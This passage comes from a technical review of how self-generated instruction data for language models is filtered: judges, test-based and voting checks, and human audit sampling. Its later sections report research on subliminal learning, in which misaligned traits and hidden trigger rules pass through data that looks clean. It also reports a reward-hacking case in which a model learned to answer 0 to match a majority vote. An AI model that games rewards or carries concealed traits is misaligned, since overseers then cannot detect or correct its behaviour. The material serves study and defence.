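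Judges also tend to prefer long answers, according to the overview in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). In Humpback's data, the pairs that scored at least 4 had longer answers than the pool as a whole, but those above 4.5 had slightly shorter ones. One of I-SHEEP's scoring prompts called for succinct answers, and it did about as well on IFEval as a simpler prompt that didn't.

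Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* that comparing two answers is more stable than scoring each one, and less affected by length and surface style. For filtering, the judge also needs a way to reject both answers, since both may be bad. In their experiments, the judge could choose one answer, call both good, or call both bad.

### Errors that the writer and judge share

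Some of a judge's mistakes are random, and asking it the same question several times reduces them. Qi and colleagues had the model judge each answer several times, counted an answer as right or wrong only if a large enough share of the verdicts agreed, and discarded the rest. Raising the required share made the verdicts more accurate. Asking the judge different kinds of question also helps. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three scoring methods, Qwen2-72B's gap on mathematics was 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for each method alone.

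Neither remedy does much about a false belief, which affects the writing and the judging alike. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 answers. Of these, 600 are right, 300 contain careless slips and 100 repeat a misconception. As a judge, it accepts 90 percent of the right answers, 10 percent of the slips and 90 percent of the misconceptions:

| Answers | Before filtering | After filtering |
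|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 540 |
| Careless slips | 300 | 30 |
| Misconceptions | 100 | 90 |
| Share that are right | 60% | 82% |
| Share that are misconceptions | 10% | 14% |

The filter succeeds when measured by precision, but the misconception makes up a larger share of the training data after filtering. Fine-tuning also reinforces the misconception more consistently than it reinforces scattered slips.

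Another model used as the judge may share the misconception. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors grow more similar as models become more capable. The gains across model families show that an outside judge is still better than none, but the benefit may shrink over time.

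### Reproducing a pair instead of rating it

A model can also test a pair by trying to recreate part of it. *HSS-Synth* (2026) applies this to backtranslation. A model answers the generated instruction, and the method keeps the pair only if the new answer is consistent with the original passage. This could filter out the sports coaching example, since a normal answer to the owner's request would look nothing like the company's advertisement.

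*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reconstruction for training as well as filtering, and needs no human-written seed pairs. It treats each passage of text that contains a question mark as a question and the rest as answers. One model learns to write answers for the questions and another to write questions for the answers. Each takes the other's output as input and is trained to reproduce the original text. An optional final filter drops the 5 percent of pairs that the models reconstruct worst. The filter raised the average score on four benchmarks from 53.2 to 54.2 with one dataset and left it unchanged at about 51 with another.

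A stricter version can fail badly. Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026), in *FALCON*, generated pairs of plain-language questions and database queries with small open models. They compared several filters on 181 pairs that people had labelled, of which about 84 percent were good. One filter, taken from an earlier method, fine-tunes the 3-billion-parameter generator on the unfiltered pairs and rejects any query that it can't reproduce in three attempts. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

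| Filter | Good pairs kept, of 153 | Bad pairs kept, of 28 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 28 | 85% |
| Fine-tuned 3B generator reproduces the query | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama 70B reproduces the query | 15 | 2 | 88% |
| Llama 70B rates the pair | 146 | 20 | 88% |
| Small model trained to judge pairs | 142 | 8 | 95% |

The fine-tuned generator accepted no bad pairs, but it discarded 96 percent of the good ones. The six it kept were presumably among the easiest, which defeats the purpose of a method designed to produce difficult queries. Lee and colleagues suggest that the technique doesn't transfer to small models, but size can't be the whole explanation, because a model more than 20 times larger kept only 10 percent of the good pairs by the same method. A complicated query can be written correctly in many ways, so a model's failure to produce a particular version in three attempts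 is weak evidence that the version is wrong.

Rating did little better, for the opposite reason. Llama 70B accepted 20 of the 28 bad pairs, so precision rose by only three points. So many pairs were already good that there was little room for improvement, and every good pair discarded was a significant loss. The best filter was a small separate model that Lee and colleagues had trained on more than 9,000 examples derived from a human-written benchmark. They had deliberately corrupted half of the examples, and the other half were correct pairs that the generator had not written.

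## Checking answers by tests and agreement

Developers can check some answers without having a model rate them. They can run a program and compare its output with the expected output, or compare the answer to a math problem with other attempts at the same problem. In self-alignment, however, the model usually writes both the tests and the other attempts, so its mistakes can still affect the check.

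### Running the model's own tests

In SelfCodeAlign, the base model CodeQwen1.5-7B writes all the tasks, answers and tests. It generates each task from programming concepts, then produces several outputs, each with an answer and some tests. A test calls the function with a particular input and compares the result with an expected output. A program runs each answer with its tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage. The program then discards the answers that fail and picks one of the passing answers at random.

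Wei and colleagues collected 74,000 instruction pairs this way. Fine-tuning on them raised CodeQwen's score on HumanEval+ from 45.7 to 67.1 percent. Its scores on other programming benchmarks rose less, for example from 60.2 to 65.2 percent on MBPP+ and from 21.8 to 23.4 percent on a set of recent competition problems.

The comparison with GPT-4o's answers, which gave nearly the same score (65.9 percent), was uneven because only CodeQwen's answers went through the test filter. GPT-4o, the stronger model, wrote one answer per task, and its faulty answers stayed in the data. Its answers might well have given a higher score than CodeQwen's if the researchers had filtered them too.

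A smaller experiment isolates the filter's contribution. Wei and colleagues changed only which answer they paired with each task:

| Answers used for training | Pairs | Share passing their tests | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.7% |
| Failing answers only | 15,600 | 0% | 57.9% |
| Random answers | 15,600 | 24% | 61.6% |
| Random answers, larger set | 27,700 | 24% | 61.6% |
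| Passing answers only | 15,600 | 100% | 65.2% |

Random answers added about 16 points, and the filter added another 3.6, or six problems out of 164. Even failing answers added 12. A model can still learn the right form from faulty answers, and some of the failing ones may have been correct code with a wrong test. The six-problem gain could partly be chance, but failing, random and passing answers ranked in the order one would expect if correctness matters.

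The filter may also have changed the mix of tasks. Only 15,600 of the 27,700 tasks seem to have had a passing answer. If so, the filter removed many tasks that were too hard for the model, along with the wrong answers.

The full procedure improved four other base models. StarCoder2-3B gained 8 points on HumanEval+ and DeepSeek-Coder-33B gained 21. A stronger model presumably writes better tasks, answers and tests, but the experiment does not separate these effects.

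### When the test is wrong too

Suppose, as an invented example, that the task is to write a function that recognises leap years. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a century year must be divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one. The model writes four outputs, each with a test for 1900:

| Rule in the answer | Expected result for 1900 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | Not a leap year | Passes |
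| Divisible by 4 | Leap year | Passes |
| Divisible by 4 | Not a leap year | Fails |
| Correct rule | Leap year | Fails |

Two answers pass and one of them is wrong, so picking one at random has a 50% chance of adding a wrong answer to the training data. The sandbox cannot detect the error, because the same misconception produced both the code and the test. The filter also discards a correct answer because its test is wrong.

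Weak tests cause similar trouble. If the model had tested only 2023 and 2024, both rules would have passed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the generated tests may be wrong and call for research on better ones.

The expected output is the hardest part of a test to get right. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (Zhang, Cheng and Hu, 2026) cites several studies in which models wrote usable test inputs but often gave the wrong expected outputs. This is one reason to compare several answers with each other instead of checking them against expected outputs written by a model.

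### Majority voting

In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and a program takes the most common final answer. Suppose the model is right 60 percent of the time and its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one attempt makes a mistake in the next no more likely. The probability that at least three of five answers are right is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

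With 40 percent accuracy, the same calculation gives 0.32, so voting makes a model that is usually wrong less accurate, although it helps one that is usually right. Voting works better if the wrong answers all differ, because two matching right answers out of five are then enough to win. A model with 40 percent accuracy would get at least two right 66 percent of the time.

This calculation fails when attempts share errors. Suppose the 60 percent is an average over two equally common kinds of problem. The model gets the first kind right 90 percent of the time. It gets the second kind right only 30 percent of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer because of a misconception. A majority of five is right on 99 percent of the first kind and 16 percent of the second, for an average of 58 percent, slightly worse than a single attempt. Adding more votes brings the average closer to 50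 percent, because the majority becomes almost always right on the first kind and almost always wrong on the second.

Voting can still work as a filter in this example. If a developer keeps only the problems on which all five answers agree, 38 percent remain, and 78 percent of those have the right answer. Nearly all of the other 22 percent contain the misconception.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) encountered an extreme case of shared error in *SeRL*. They started with two instruction-tuned models, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and 500 mathematics problems. Each model wrote new problems and answered each one 16 times. Reinforcement learning then rewarded every answer that matched the most common one.

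When Fang and colleagues removed their filter on the level of agreement, the LLaMA model learned to end its solutions with the answer 0. In one example, it correctly converted a point to the polar coordinates (3, π/2), then gave 0 as its final answer. Identical answers always match the majority, so the average reward kept rising while accuracy fell. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the model scored 47.6 percent before training, 11.6 percent after training without the filter, and 52.6 percent after training with it.

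### Too much or too little agreement

Fang and colleagues' filter keeps a problem only if between 20 and 80 percent of the 16 answers match the most common one, which means 4 to 12 answers. Below that range the majority is unreliable, and above it the model either has little left to learn from the problem or has started giving the same answer to everything.

These limits suit reinforcement learning, which needs some answers to receive higher rewards than others. They would make less sense for choosing correct answers to fine-tune on, because the filter discards problems with near-unanimous answers, where the majority is most likely to be right, and keeps some where only a quarter of the answers agree.

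Voting predicted correctness much better than the smaller model's own ratings did. Fang and colleagues compared both with the true verdicts on MATH-500, using cosine similarity, where 1 means perfect agreement. Voting scored 0.75 and the model's ratings scored 0.17. When they trained the model on 7,500 existing problems, it scored 49.8 percent on MATH-500 with rewards from voting and 49.7 percent with rewards from the true answers.

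However, fine-tuning the same model on its majority answers lowered its score from 47.6 to 44.6 percent. Fine-tuning on answers known to be correct also gave 44.6 percent, so errors in the vote do not explain the drop. A model that has already been tuned may gain little from imitating its own answers, even when they are right.

### Comparing the vote with a planned answer

In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) have a model read two seed questions, reason about them step by step, and write a new question with a solution. The model then answers the new question several times without seeing that solution. The filter drops the question if the majority answer differs from the answer in the original solution, called the target.

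The target answer can be more reliable because the model may choose it before finishing the question. For example, the model could start with 3 and −5 and construct x² + 2x − 15 = 0, which has them as its solutions. Later attempts have to solve the equation from scratch. If they reach the same numbers, that is better evidence than five repetitions of one method, although a shared misconception could still affect both constructing and solving the equation.

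In the main experiment, the tuned model Qwen3-4B wrote the data, and Yu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning. They averaged the results over four benchmarks in mathematics and science:

| Filter | Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| At least half the answers agree | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| Majority matches the target | 2,926 | 57.2% |

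When Yu and colleagues limited each set to 893 problems, checking against the target still raised the average from 50.9 to 54.2 percent, so the smaller number of problems does not explain the gain. Reasoning while writing the target was also important. Without it, only 646 of 5,000 targets matched the majority, and the model trained on those problems averaged 45.1 percent.

The results were weaker when the base model supplied the answers. Requiring at least half of the answers to agree changed the average by −0.7 to +2.1 points, depending on how the questions and answers were produced. These experiments are closer to the case of a weakly aligned model, but they did not include the check against the target.

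For open-ended instructions, which have no final answer to compare, Yu and colleagues used the tuned model Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and a separate reward model. The reward model scores several answers to an instruction, and the lowest score becomes the instruction's score. If one instruction gets answers scored 7, 6 and 6, and another gets 9, 8 and 1, the first scores higher, 6 against 1. The idea is presumably that a clear, manageable instruction seldom leads to a terrible answer.

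This filter chose the best of 32 instructions generated from each pair of seeds. It raised the average score on two chat benchmarks only from 53.9 to 54.7, with one score rising and the other falling. The gain was larger for instructions written by people, from 46.8 to 50.7. The method depends on another model's evaluation, so it is closer to scoring than to voting.

### Comparing what programs do

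A vote on the text of programs would rarely produce a majority, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. ConSelf, the method by Zhang and colleagues, compares their behaviour instead. They tested it on three tuned programming models, using 19,764 existing problems with test inputs but no expected outputs. The model writes 15 programs for each problem. A computer runs them all and groups those that give the same outputs on every input. If pⱼ is the share of programs in group j, the variation in behaviour is

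entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Programs that crash on every input do not count. If none crash and the groups contain 12, 2 and 1 programs, the entropy is about 0.63. It would be 2.71 if all 15 programs behaved differently and zero if they all behaved the same.

ConSelf rescales these values to between 0 and 1 and drops problems whose entropy is zero or above a threshold. If 2.71 is the highest value in the dataset, the 12-2-1 problem gets 0.23, below the 0.3 threshold that Zhang and colleagues used for two of the models. A problem with five groups of three programs gets 0.59, so the filter drops it.

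Training on pairs of programs from the remaining problems makes the model more likely to write the program whose outputs agree most with those of the other programs, and less likely to write one whose outputs agree less. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Zhang and colleagues used the true test results to measure the share of pairs in which the preferred program was correct and the other was wrong. This share rose from about 15 percent with almost no filtering to over 60 percent with the strictest filter. But the trained model did best at a threshold of 0.3, because stricter filters left too few problems.

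The three models gained between 1.1 and 2.8 points on average over several programming benchmarks. Without the entropy filter, two of them performed worse than before training.

Entropy also predicted success better than the model's own confidence did. For DeepSeek-Coder, entropy had a correlation of −0.71 with the share of programs that passed the true tests, compared with only −0.05 for the programs' negative log-probability. Entropy's correlation was much weaker for CodeLlama-7B, at −0.33. Entropy is zero both when the model always solves a problem and when it always gets it wrong in the same way, so it cannot distinguish the two cases, and ConSelf drops both kinds of problem.

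### Programs that check instructions

Some instructions outside programming contain requirements that code can check, such as a word limit. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoIF, a method in which a model writes both the training data and the checking programs. The models that wrote the data, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, were already tuned.

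AutoIF starts with a few handwritten constraints, and the model generates more. For each constraint, the model writes several checking programs and several test cases. AutoIF keeps a test case only if more than half of the programs handle it correctly, and keeps a program only if it handles more than half of the test cases correctly. In the leap-year example, this comparison could expose an isolated wrong test, but not an error common to most of the outputs.

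AutoIF then adds the constraint to a real user's question and keeps the answers that pass more than half of the checking programs. In one example, the user asks whether the assistant knows the Occupational English Test (OET), and the answer must be under 20 characters. "Yes." passes and "Yes, I'm familiar with OET." fails, but "No." would also pass because the program checks only the length.

A program also can't check whether a constraint makes sense for a question. Dong and colleagues mention a request for a news article with a two-word limit. They have the model rate combinations of question and constraint from 1 to 10 and discard those below 8, so AutoIF still relies partly on self-scoring. With Qwen2-72B, 123,000 candidates yielded only 10,000 examples for fine-tuning.

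Training LLaMA3-70B-Instruct on its own filtered data raised the share of IFEval prompts on which it met every requirement from 77.8 to 80.2 percent, a gain of about 13 prompts. To measure the effect of the checks, Dong and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2-7B on data from Qwen2-72B. Removing all the quality checks lowered the smaller model's scores on two instruction-following benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.8 points. Comparing programs with test cases was the most valuable single check.

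### Round trips between questions and answers

AutoIF also has the model describe each checking program in words. Another model compares the description with the original constraint, and the filter drops the constraint if the two contradict each other. This round trip tests whether the constraint's meaning survives conversion into code and back.

Shen and colleagues apply the same idea to whole instruction pairs in Cycle-Instruct, starting from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. One copy of the model writes answers and the other writes questions. Both always learn to reproduce the original text, so errors in the generated text do not directly become training targets at this stage. But the finished dataset includes generated answers, and later fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce them.

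The optional filter measures how much each reconstruction differs in meaning from the original. It removes the worst 5 percent within each group of similar texts, to avoid discarding mostly one kind of text. This share is fixed, so the filter removes 5 percent however many of the pairs are bad. Filtering raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.7 to 52.0 with data from dialogues, and from 50.6 to 51.1 with data from how-to articles.

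A small distance shows that the question and answer belong together, but the answer can still be false. For example, a model can easily recover a question about Australia's capital from the false answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The correct answer "Canberra" might score worse, because many other questions have the same answer.

### Tasks beyond these checks

None of these checks can show whether a story is good, advice is wise or an essay is fair. Answers to a request for advice, for example, can differ completely and all be good. Fang and colleagues note that voting also doesn't suit mathematical proofs, where the reasoning matters more than the final statement.

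One suggestion is to turn knowledge questions into multiple-choice questions so that voting can work. This raised LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on medical exam questions from 53.4 to 56.9 percent, close to the 57.2 percent it reached after training on 10,200 questions with true answers. But voting on the option does not check the accompanying explanation, and a long factual answer may contain dozens of claims with no options to choose from.

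These checks also don't measure safety. Insecure code can pass every functional test, and five accurate answers to a dangerous request will agree with each other. For all these tasks, a developer has to rely on a model's judgement or have people read the pairs.

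## Human review and the faults that reading cannot reveal

Reading pairs is slow, so people usually read a small sample and estimate the quality of the rest from it. Wang and colleagues did this by randomly drawing 200 of the 52,445 instructions generated by GPT-3, with one example of each. One of the researchers marked the instruction, the input and the answer separately.

### The audit of GPT-3's data

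| Question | Yes | Pairs out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% | 184 |
| Is the input suitable for the instruction? | 79% | 158 |
| Is the answer correct and acceptable? | 58% | 116 |
| Are all three sound? | 54% | 108 |

Of the 92 faulty pairs, 84 had a bad answer, but GPT-3 was often responding to a bad instruction or input. Between 142 and 158 pairs had a valid instruction and a suitable input, depending on how many pairs had both faults. GPT-3's answer was acceptable in 108 of these, or 68 to 76 percent, compared with 58 percent of all pairs.

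In one sound pair, the instruction is to count the letters and vowels in a word, the input is "hello", and the answer is five letters and two vowels. In a faulty pair, the instruction is to work out an author's attitude to part-time work, but there is no text by any author. GPT-3 wrote a paragraph about part-time work inside its answer, then concluded that the author seemed positive. The reviewer rejected the input but accepted the answer. Training on such a pair could teach a model to invent a missing text instead of asking for it.

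The reviewer was sometimes generous. One pair marked as sound explains how to tie shoelaces to someone who has never done it, with steps that include wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the loose end. In another approved pair, GPT-3 answered a request for a random password with a Python function, although the reviewer rejected a Python answer to the question about salary. A stricter reader would probably have passed fewer than 54 percent.

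Because the researchers sampled instructions first, an instruction with five examples had the same chance of selection as one with a single example. The 54 percent therefore weights each instruction equally, and the share among all 82,439 examples may differ.

Wang and colleagues point out that *Unnatural Instructions* (2022), a similar dataset, used a version of InstructGPT as its generator and took its seed tasks from an existing collection. OpenAI had already tuned InstructGPT to follow instructions, so the dataset doesn't provide a second measurement of a base model. Any difference between the two datasets' error rates could come from the generator, the seeds or the reviewers.

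### What a sample of 200 can show

A different random sample would have given a slightly different result. For a share p in a sample of n pairs, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46/200) ≈ 0.07

The same reviewer reading the whole dataset would therefore probably have passed between 47 and 61 percent. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs, and a margin of one point takes about 9,500. The size of the dataset hardly affects the margin, so a sample of 200 pairs is about as precise for a dataset of five million as for one of 50,000. That sample is precise enough to show that the data need filtering.

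A random sample of 200 pairs is too small to reveal rare faults reliably. If a share q of the pairs have some fault, the chance that the sample includes none of them is (1 − q)²⁰⁰, which is still 5 percent when q is about 1.5 percent. A reviewer who finds no dangerous instructions in the sample therefore can't rule out nearly 800 of them among all 52,445 pairs. If one pair in a thousand is dangerous, or about 52 in the dataset, the reviewer has only an 18 percent chance of seeing one.

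A few hundred pairs could matter, since the STAR-1 safety dataset has only 1,000 examples. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would require reading about 30,000 pairs and finding no cases.

### Choosing reviewers and measuring their agreement

These margins do not account for the reviewer's own mistakes. Only one person read the 200 pairs, so the audit does not show how much a second reader would have disagreed.

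Wang and colleagues measured agreement on a related job, rating trained models' answers to 252 new instructions. They thought ordinary crowdworkers couldn't judge many of these tasks, such as writing a program or translating formal logic into English, so two of the researchers who had written the instructions rated the answers. The two set the standards together, then separately rated every answer on a four-level scale without knowing which model had written it.

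Raters who pick at random still agree some of the time, so Wang and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Wang and colleagues' raters had a kappa of 0.58 on the four levels and 0.75 on whether an answer was acceptable. If two reviewers of training pairs also reached 0.75, and each accepted 54 percent of the pairs, they would agree on about 88 percent, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. They would still disagree on about 25 of 200 pairs. Real reviewers of generated data may well agree less, because Wang and colleagues' raters had a reference answer for each instruction, and newly generated pairs don't come with one.

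Li and colleagues also used human evaluators, but to judge the finished Humpback model. The evaluators saw answers from two models side by side in random order and chose the better one, or neither if neither was significantly better. Their preferences roughly matched GPT-4's. This is only weak evidence that a model could replace people in reviewing training pairs, since the better of two answers can still be wrong.

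### Uses of a small labelled set

Nobody will read 50,000 pairs closely, but a developer can use labels on a few hundred to test an automatic filter that can process all of them. Li and colleagues used 250 labelled pairs to test self-scoring in this way. The labelled set has to include pairs that the filter rejects, or the developer can't measure recall.

Labels also help to set a filter's threshold. In an invented example, a model scores 200 labelled pairs from 1 to 10, and people have judged 108 of them good and 92 bad:

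| Lowest score kept | Good pairs kept | Bad pairs kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 60 | 63% | 93% |
| 8 | 80 | 25 | 76% | 74% |
| 9 | 40 | 8 | 83% | 37% |

In a dataset of 52,445 similar pairs, a threshold of 8 would keep about 21,000 good pairs and 6,600 bad ones. A threshold of 9 would keep about 10,500 good and 2,100 bad. The right choice depends on how many pairs the developer needs and how much damage a bad one does. Choosing the threshold that looks best on these labels probably overstates its precision a little, so a fair test needs fresh labels.

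The fewer bad pairs a set contains, the less precisely it can measure how often a filter accepts them. In Lee and colleagues' comparison of filters for database queries, the best filter accepted eight of 28 bad pairs, or 29 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 47 percent.

A person who reads pairs can also notice a kind of fault that no one thought to check for. After seeing the invented paragraph about part-time work, a developer could search for other instructions that mention an author, a paragraph or a list but have no input. Many instructions need no input, so someone would have to read a sample of the matches before deleting them all.

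### Sampling risky topics more heavily

A random sample wastes most of the reviewer's time if the main concern is a few dangerous subjects. Suppose a keyword search finds 2,000 pairs about medicine, weapons or law in a dataset of 52,445. A random sample of 200 would include about eight of them. If all eight were harmless, up to 31 percent of the 2,000, or about 620 pairs, could still be harmful.

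The reviewer could instead read 100 of the 2,000 flagged pairs and 100 of the others. If all 100 flagged pairs were harmless, the limit for that group would fall to 3 percent, or about 60 pairs.

The developer then has to weight the two groups by size. Say the reviewer finds ten harmful pairs in the flagged sample and one in the other. The raw rate is 11 in 200, or 5.5 percent, but this overstates the problem because the sample contains far too many risky pairs. The proper estimate is

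0.10 × 2,000 + 0.01 × 50,445 ≈ 700 pairs, or 1.3 percent

Most of these estimated 700 are extrapolated from the single harmful pair in the second sample, so the number outside the flagged topics could be anywhere from a dozen to 2,700. Oversampling the flagged topics measures the risks a developer already suspects, but it leaves fewer readings for everything else.

### Subliminal learning

Human review depends on a careful reader being able to recognise a faulty pair, given enough time. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a case in which this fails, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

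One copy of the model, the teacher, gets a prompt saying that it loves cats. It then continues lists of random-looking numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A second copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the cat prompt. When the student is later asked to name its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with the smallest add-on (rank 1) named the cat 87 percent of the time, while a student whose weights could all change named it only 3 percent of the time.

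A person reading these lists would find only numbers, and so would a program searching for the word "cat".

### Why the same starting weights matter

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and a short argument gives a reason. Call the shared weights θ₀ and the teacher's weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the change that produced the trait. The student receives an unrelated input and takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the output. For small changes, the two outputs differ by JΔ, and gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights by

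step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · step = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. For example, suppose a model has two weights, with J = (1, 2) and Δ = (0.3, 0.1). The outputs differ by 0.5, the step is η × (0.5, 1.0), and its overlap with Δ is 0.25η. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from different weights, because it can match the teacher's output by moving in another direction.

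*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from weights to behaviour, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has extra outputs that play no part in the task. The teacher learns from labelled digits, and the student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student never sees a digit or label in training, yet it recognises digits far better than chance.

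The guarantee covers only one small training step, and in longer training other examples can interfere. It also doesn't apply directly to the cat experiment, where the teacher differs from the student only in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this case. The prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and training the student reproduces that vector in its weights.

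### Signals too small to see in one pair

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how the signal builds up. They scored each number list by how much more likely the model is to produce it with the biased prompt than with neutral ones. For lists written under the biased prompt, individual scores can fall below zero, but the average can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the prompt changes the model's probabilities.

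As an invented example, suppose the prompt about cats raises the probability of the digit 7 from 10 to 12 percent. A list of ten digits with one or two sevens looks normal. But 100,000 digits would contain about 12,000 sevens instead of 10,000, a difference of more than 20 standard deviations. A statistical test could detect this if someone knew to count sevens and had unbiased lists for comparison.

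Liu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. A single list's score correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with its immediate effect on the student. When they sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group, the score's correlation with the total change after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. A filter that judges one pair at a time is poorly suited to catching an effect that is barely present in any single pair.

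The trait can be more serious than a preference for an animal. When a student was trained on numbers from a teacher with a malicious prompt, 29.55 percent of its valid responses were misaligned. Liu and colleagues reduced this to 6.45 percent by penalising movement in the direction of the trait during training, but this method requires a developer to know which trait to look for.

### Replications and limits

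Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. In their experiments it was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. When they tested the student with the same prompt, up to 50.4 percent of its answers mentioned wolves. With an empty prompt, 12.9 percent did, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 percent.

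Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, which was too low for the smallest add-ons. With a separate learning rate for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait best. Training all the weights on 500,000 different lists also transferred the preference for cats strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was much less effective.

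Feng and colleagues' figures are closer to a worst case than to normal practice, however, because they come from the learning rate that transferred the trait most. When the researchers instead chose the rate that gave the best predictions of unseen number lists, as a developer might, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred, though preferences for cats and dolphins still did.

Transfer between different models is weak. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama students on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student did so in a few percent.

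### Hidden traits in ordinary answers

Number lists are an odd kind of training data, so experiments with ordinary instructions are more relevant to filtering. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in strings of words with 97.6 percent accuracy. The teacher answered instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and a filter removed every instruction-answer pair with words related to counting letters or spelling, leaving about 11,000 pairs.

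A student from the same base model improved its letter-counting score from 27.3 to 44.1 percent after training on these answers. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6 percent, so neither the instructions nor the extra training explains the gain. A student from a different model family did not improve.

The same researchers used number lists with no names and no French to transfer a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a question contains a female name. Students followed the rule for 23.5 percent of questions with female names and never answered other questions in French. A reviewer testing that model could also easily miss the fault by using only male names.

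These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text. With text alone, the French rule needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and even then the rate peaked at 17 percent. The letter-counting result is the better guide because it also came from training on text alone, as self-alignment normally does.

Some traits that seem undetectable in the data leave faint signs. Feng and colleagues studied answers to Alpaca instructions written by a teacher model that was fond of Catholicism. Rules and a model judge had already removed the answers they flagged for this preference, but student models still picked it up. About one in 200 of the remaining answers contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of those answers but only 2 percent of the others.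 In a small test on newly generated answers, filtering with Gemini roughly halved the transfer at rank 1. A better judge can therefore remove some of the signal here, but not all of it.

### When generator and student are the same model

Self-alignment meets the condition of shared starting weights by design, but this alone does not give the student a new trait. If a model trains on unfiltered text sampled from its own probabilities under the same prompt, the updates cancel out on average because the text already matches its predictions. The student can acquire a trait only from a difference between it and the generator, which can come from the prompt, earlier fine-tuning, narrower sampling or the filter.

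Dromedary had several of these differences. The principles and worked examples were in the prompt when its base model wrote the answers, but not during training. The cat experiment had the same arrangement, with the love of cats in place of principles, and in Dromedary the transfer was the goal. But the student could also acquire tendencies that the prompt produced by accident. In the second round, a tuned model wrote the answers, so earlier fine-tuning was a further difference.

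I-SHEEP restarts from the base model and discards the previous round's weights, but the model with those weights generates the new data, so a fault could return through pairs that look clean. How often this happens in practice is unknown, because the researchers in the experiments above gave the teacher its trait deliberately. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations of the effect usually take tens of thousands of examples, which is a normal size for a self-generated dataset, so the amount of data is no obstacle.

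A filter can even introduce a trait. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used numbers from a random number generator instead of a teacher model. They estimated how each number would affect a model's favourite animal, then left selected numbers out of the training loss, which changed the animal the model named. They chose the numbers to produce this change, which an ordinary quality filter doesn't do. Still, a model that scores its own data makes thousands of choices that may share a slight bias, and reading the pairs it kept would not reveal that bias.

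Using a different base model to write the data would remove most of the risk, but that would be distillation. A developer who wants to keep self-alignment can use Dubiński and colleagues' control, which trains a second student on the same instructions but with answers written under a neutral prompt, and compare how the two students behave. The comparison needs varied questions, because many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word but brought up the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions.

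## Training with and without a filter

The most direct way to test a filter is to train one copy of a model on all the generated pairs and another on only the pairs that the filter kept. Few researchers have run this test on the raw output of a base model, and their results differ widely, largely because some faults in the data do far more harm in training than others.

### How much noise GPT-3 tolerated

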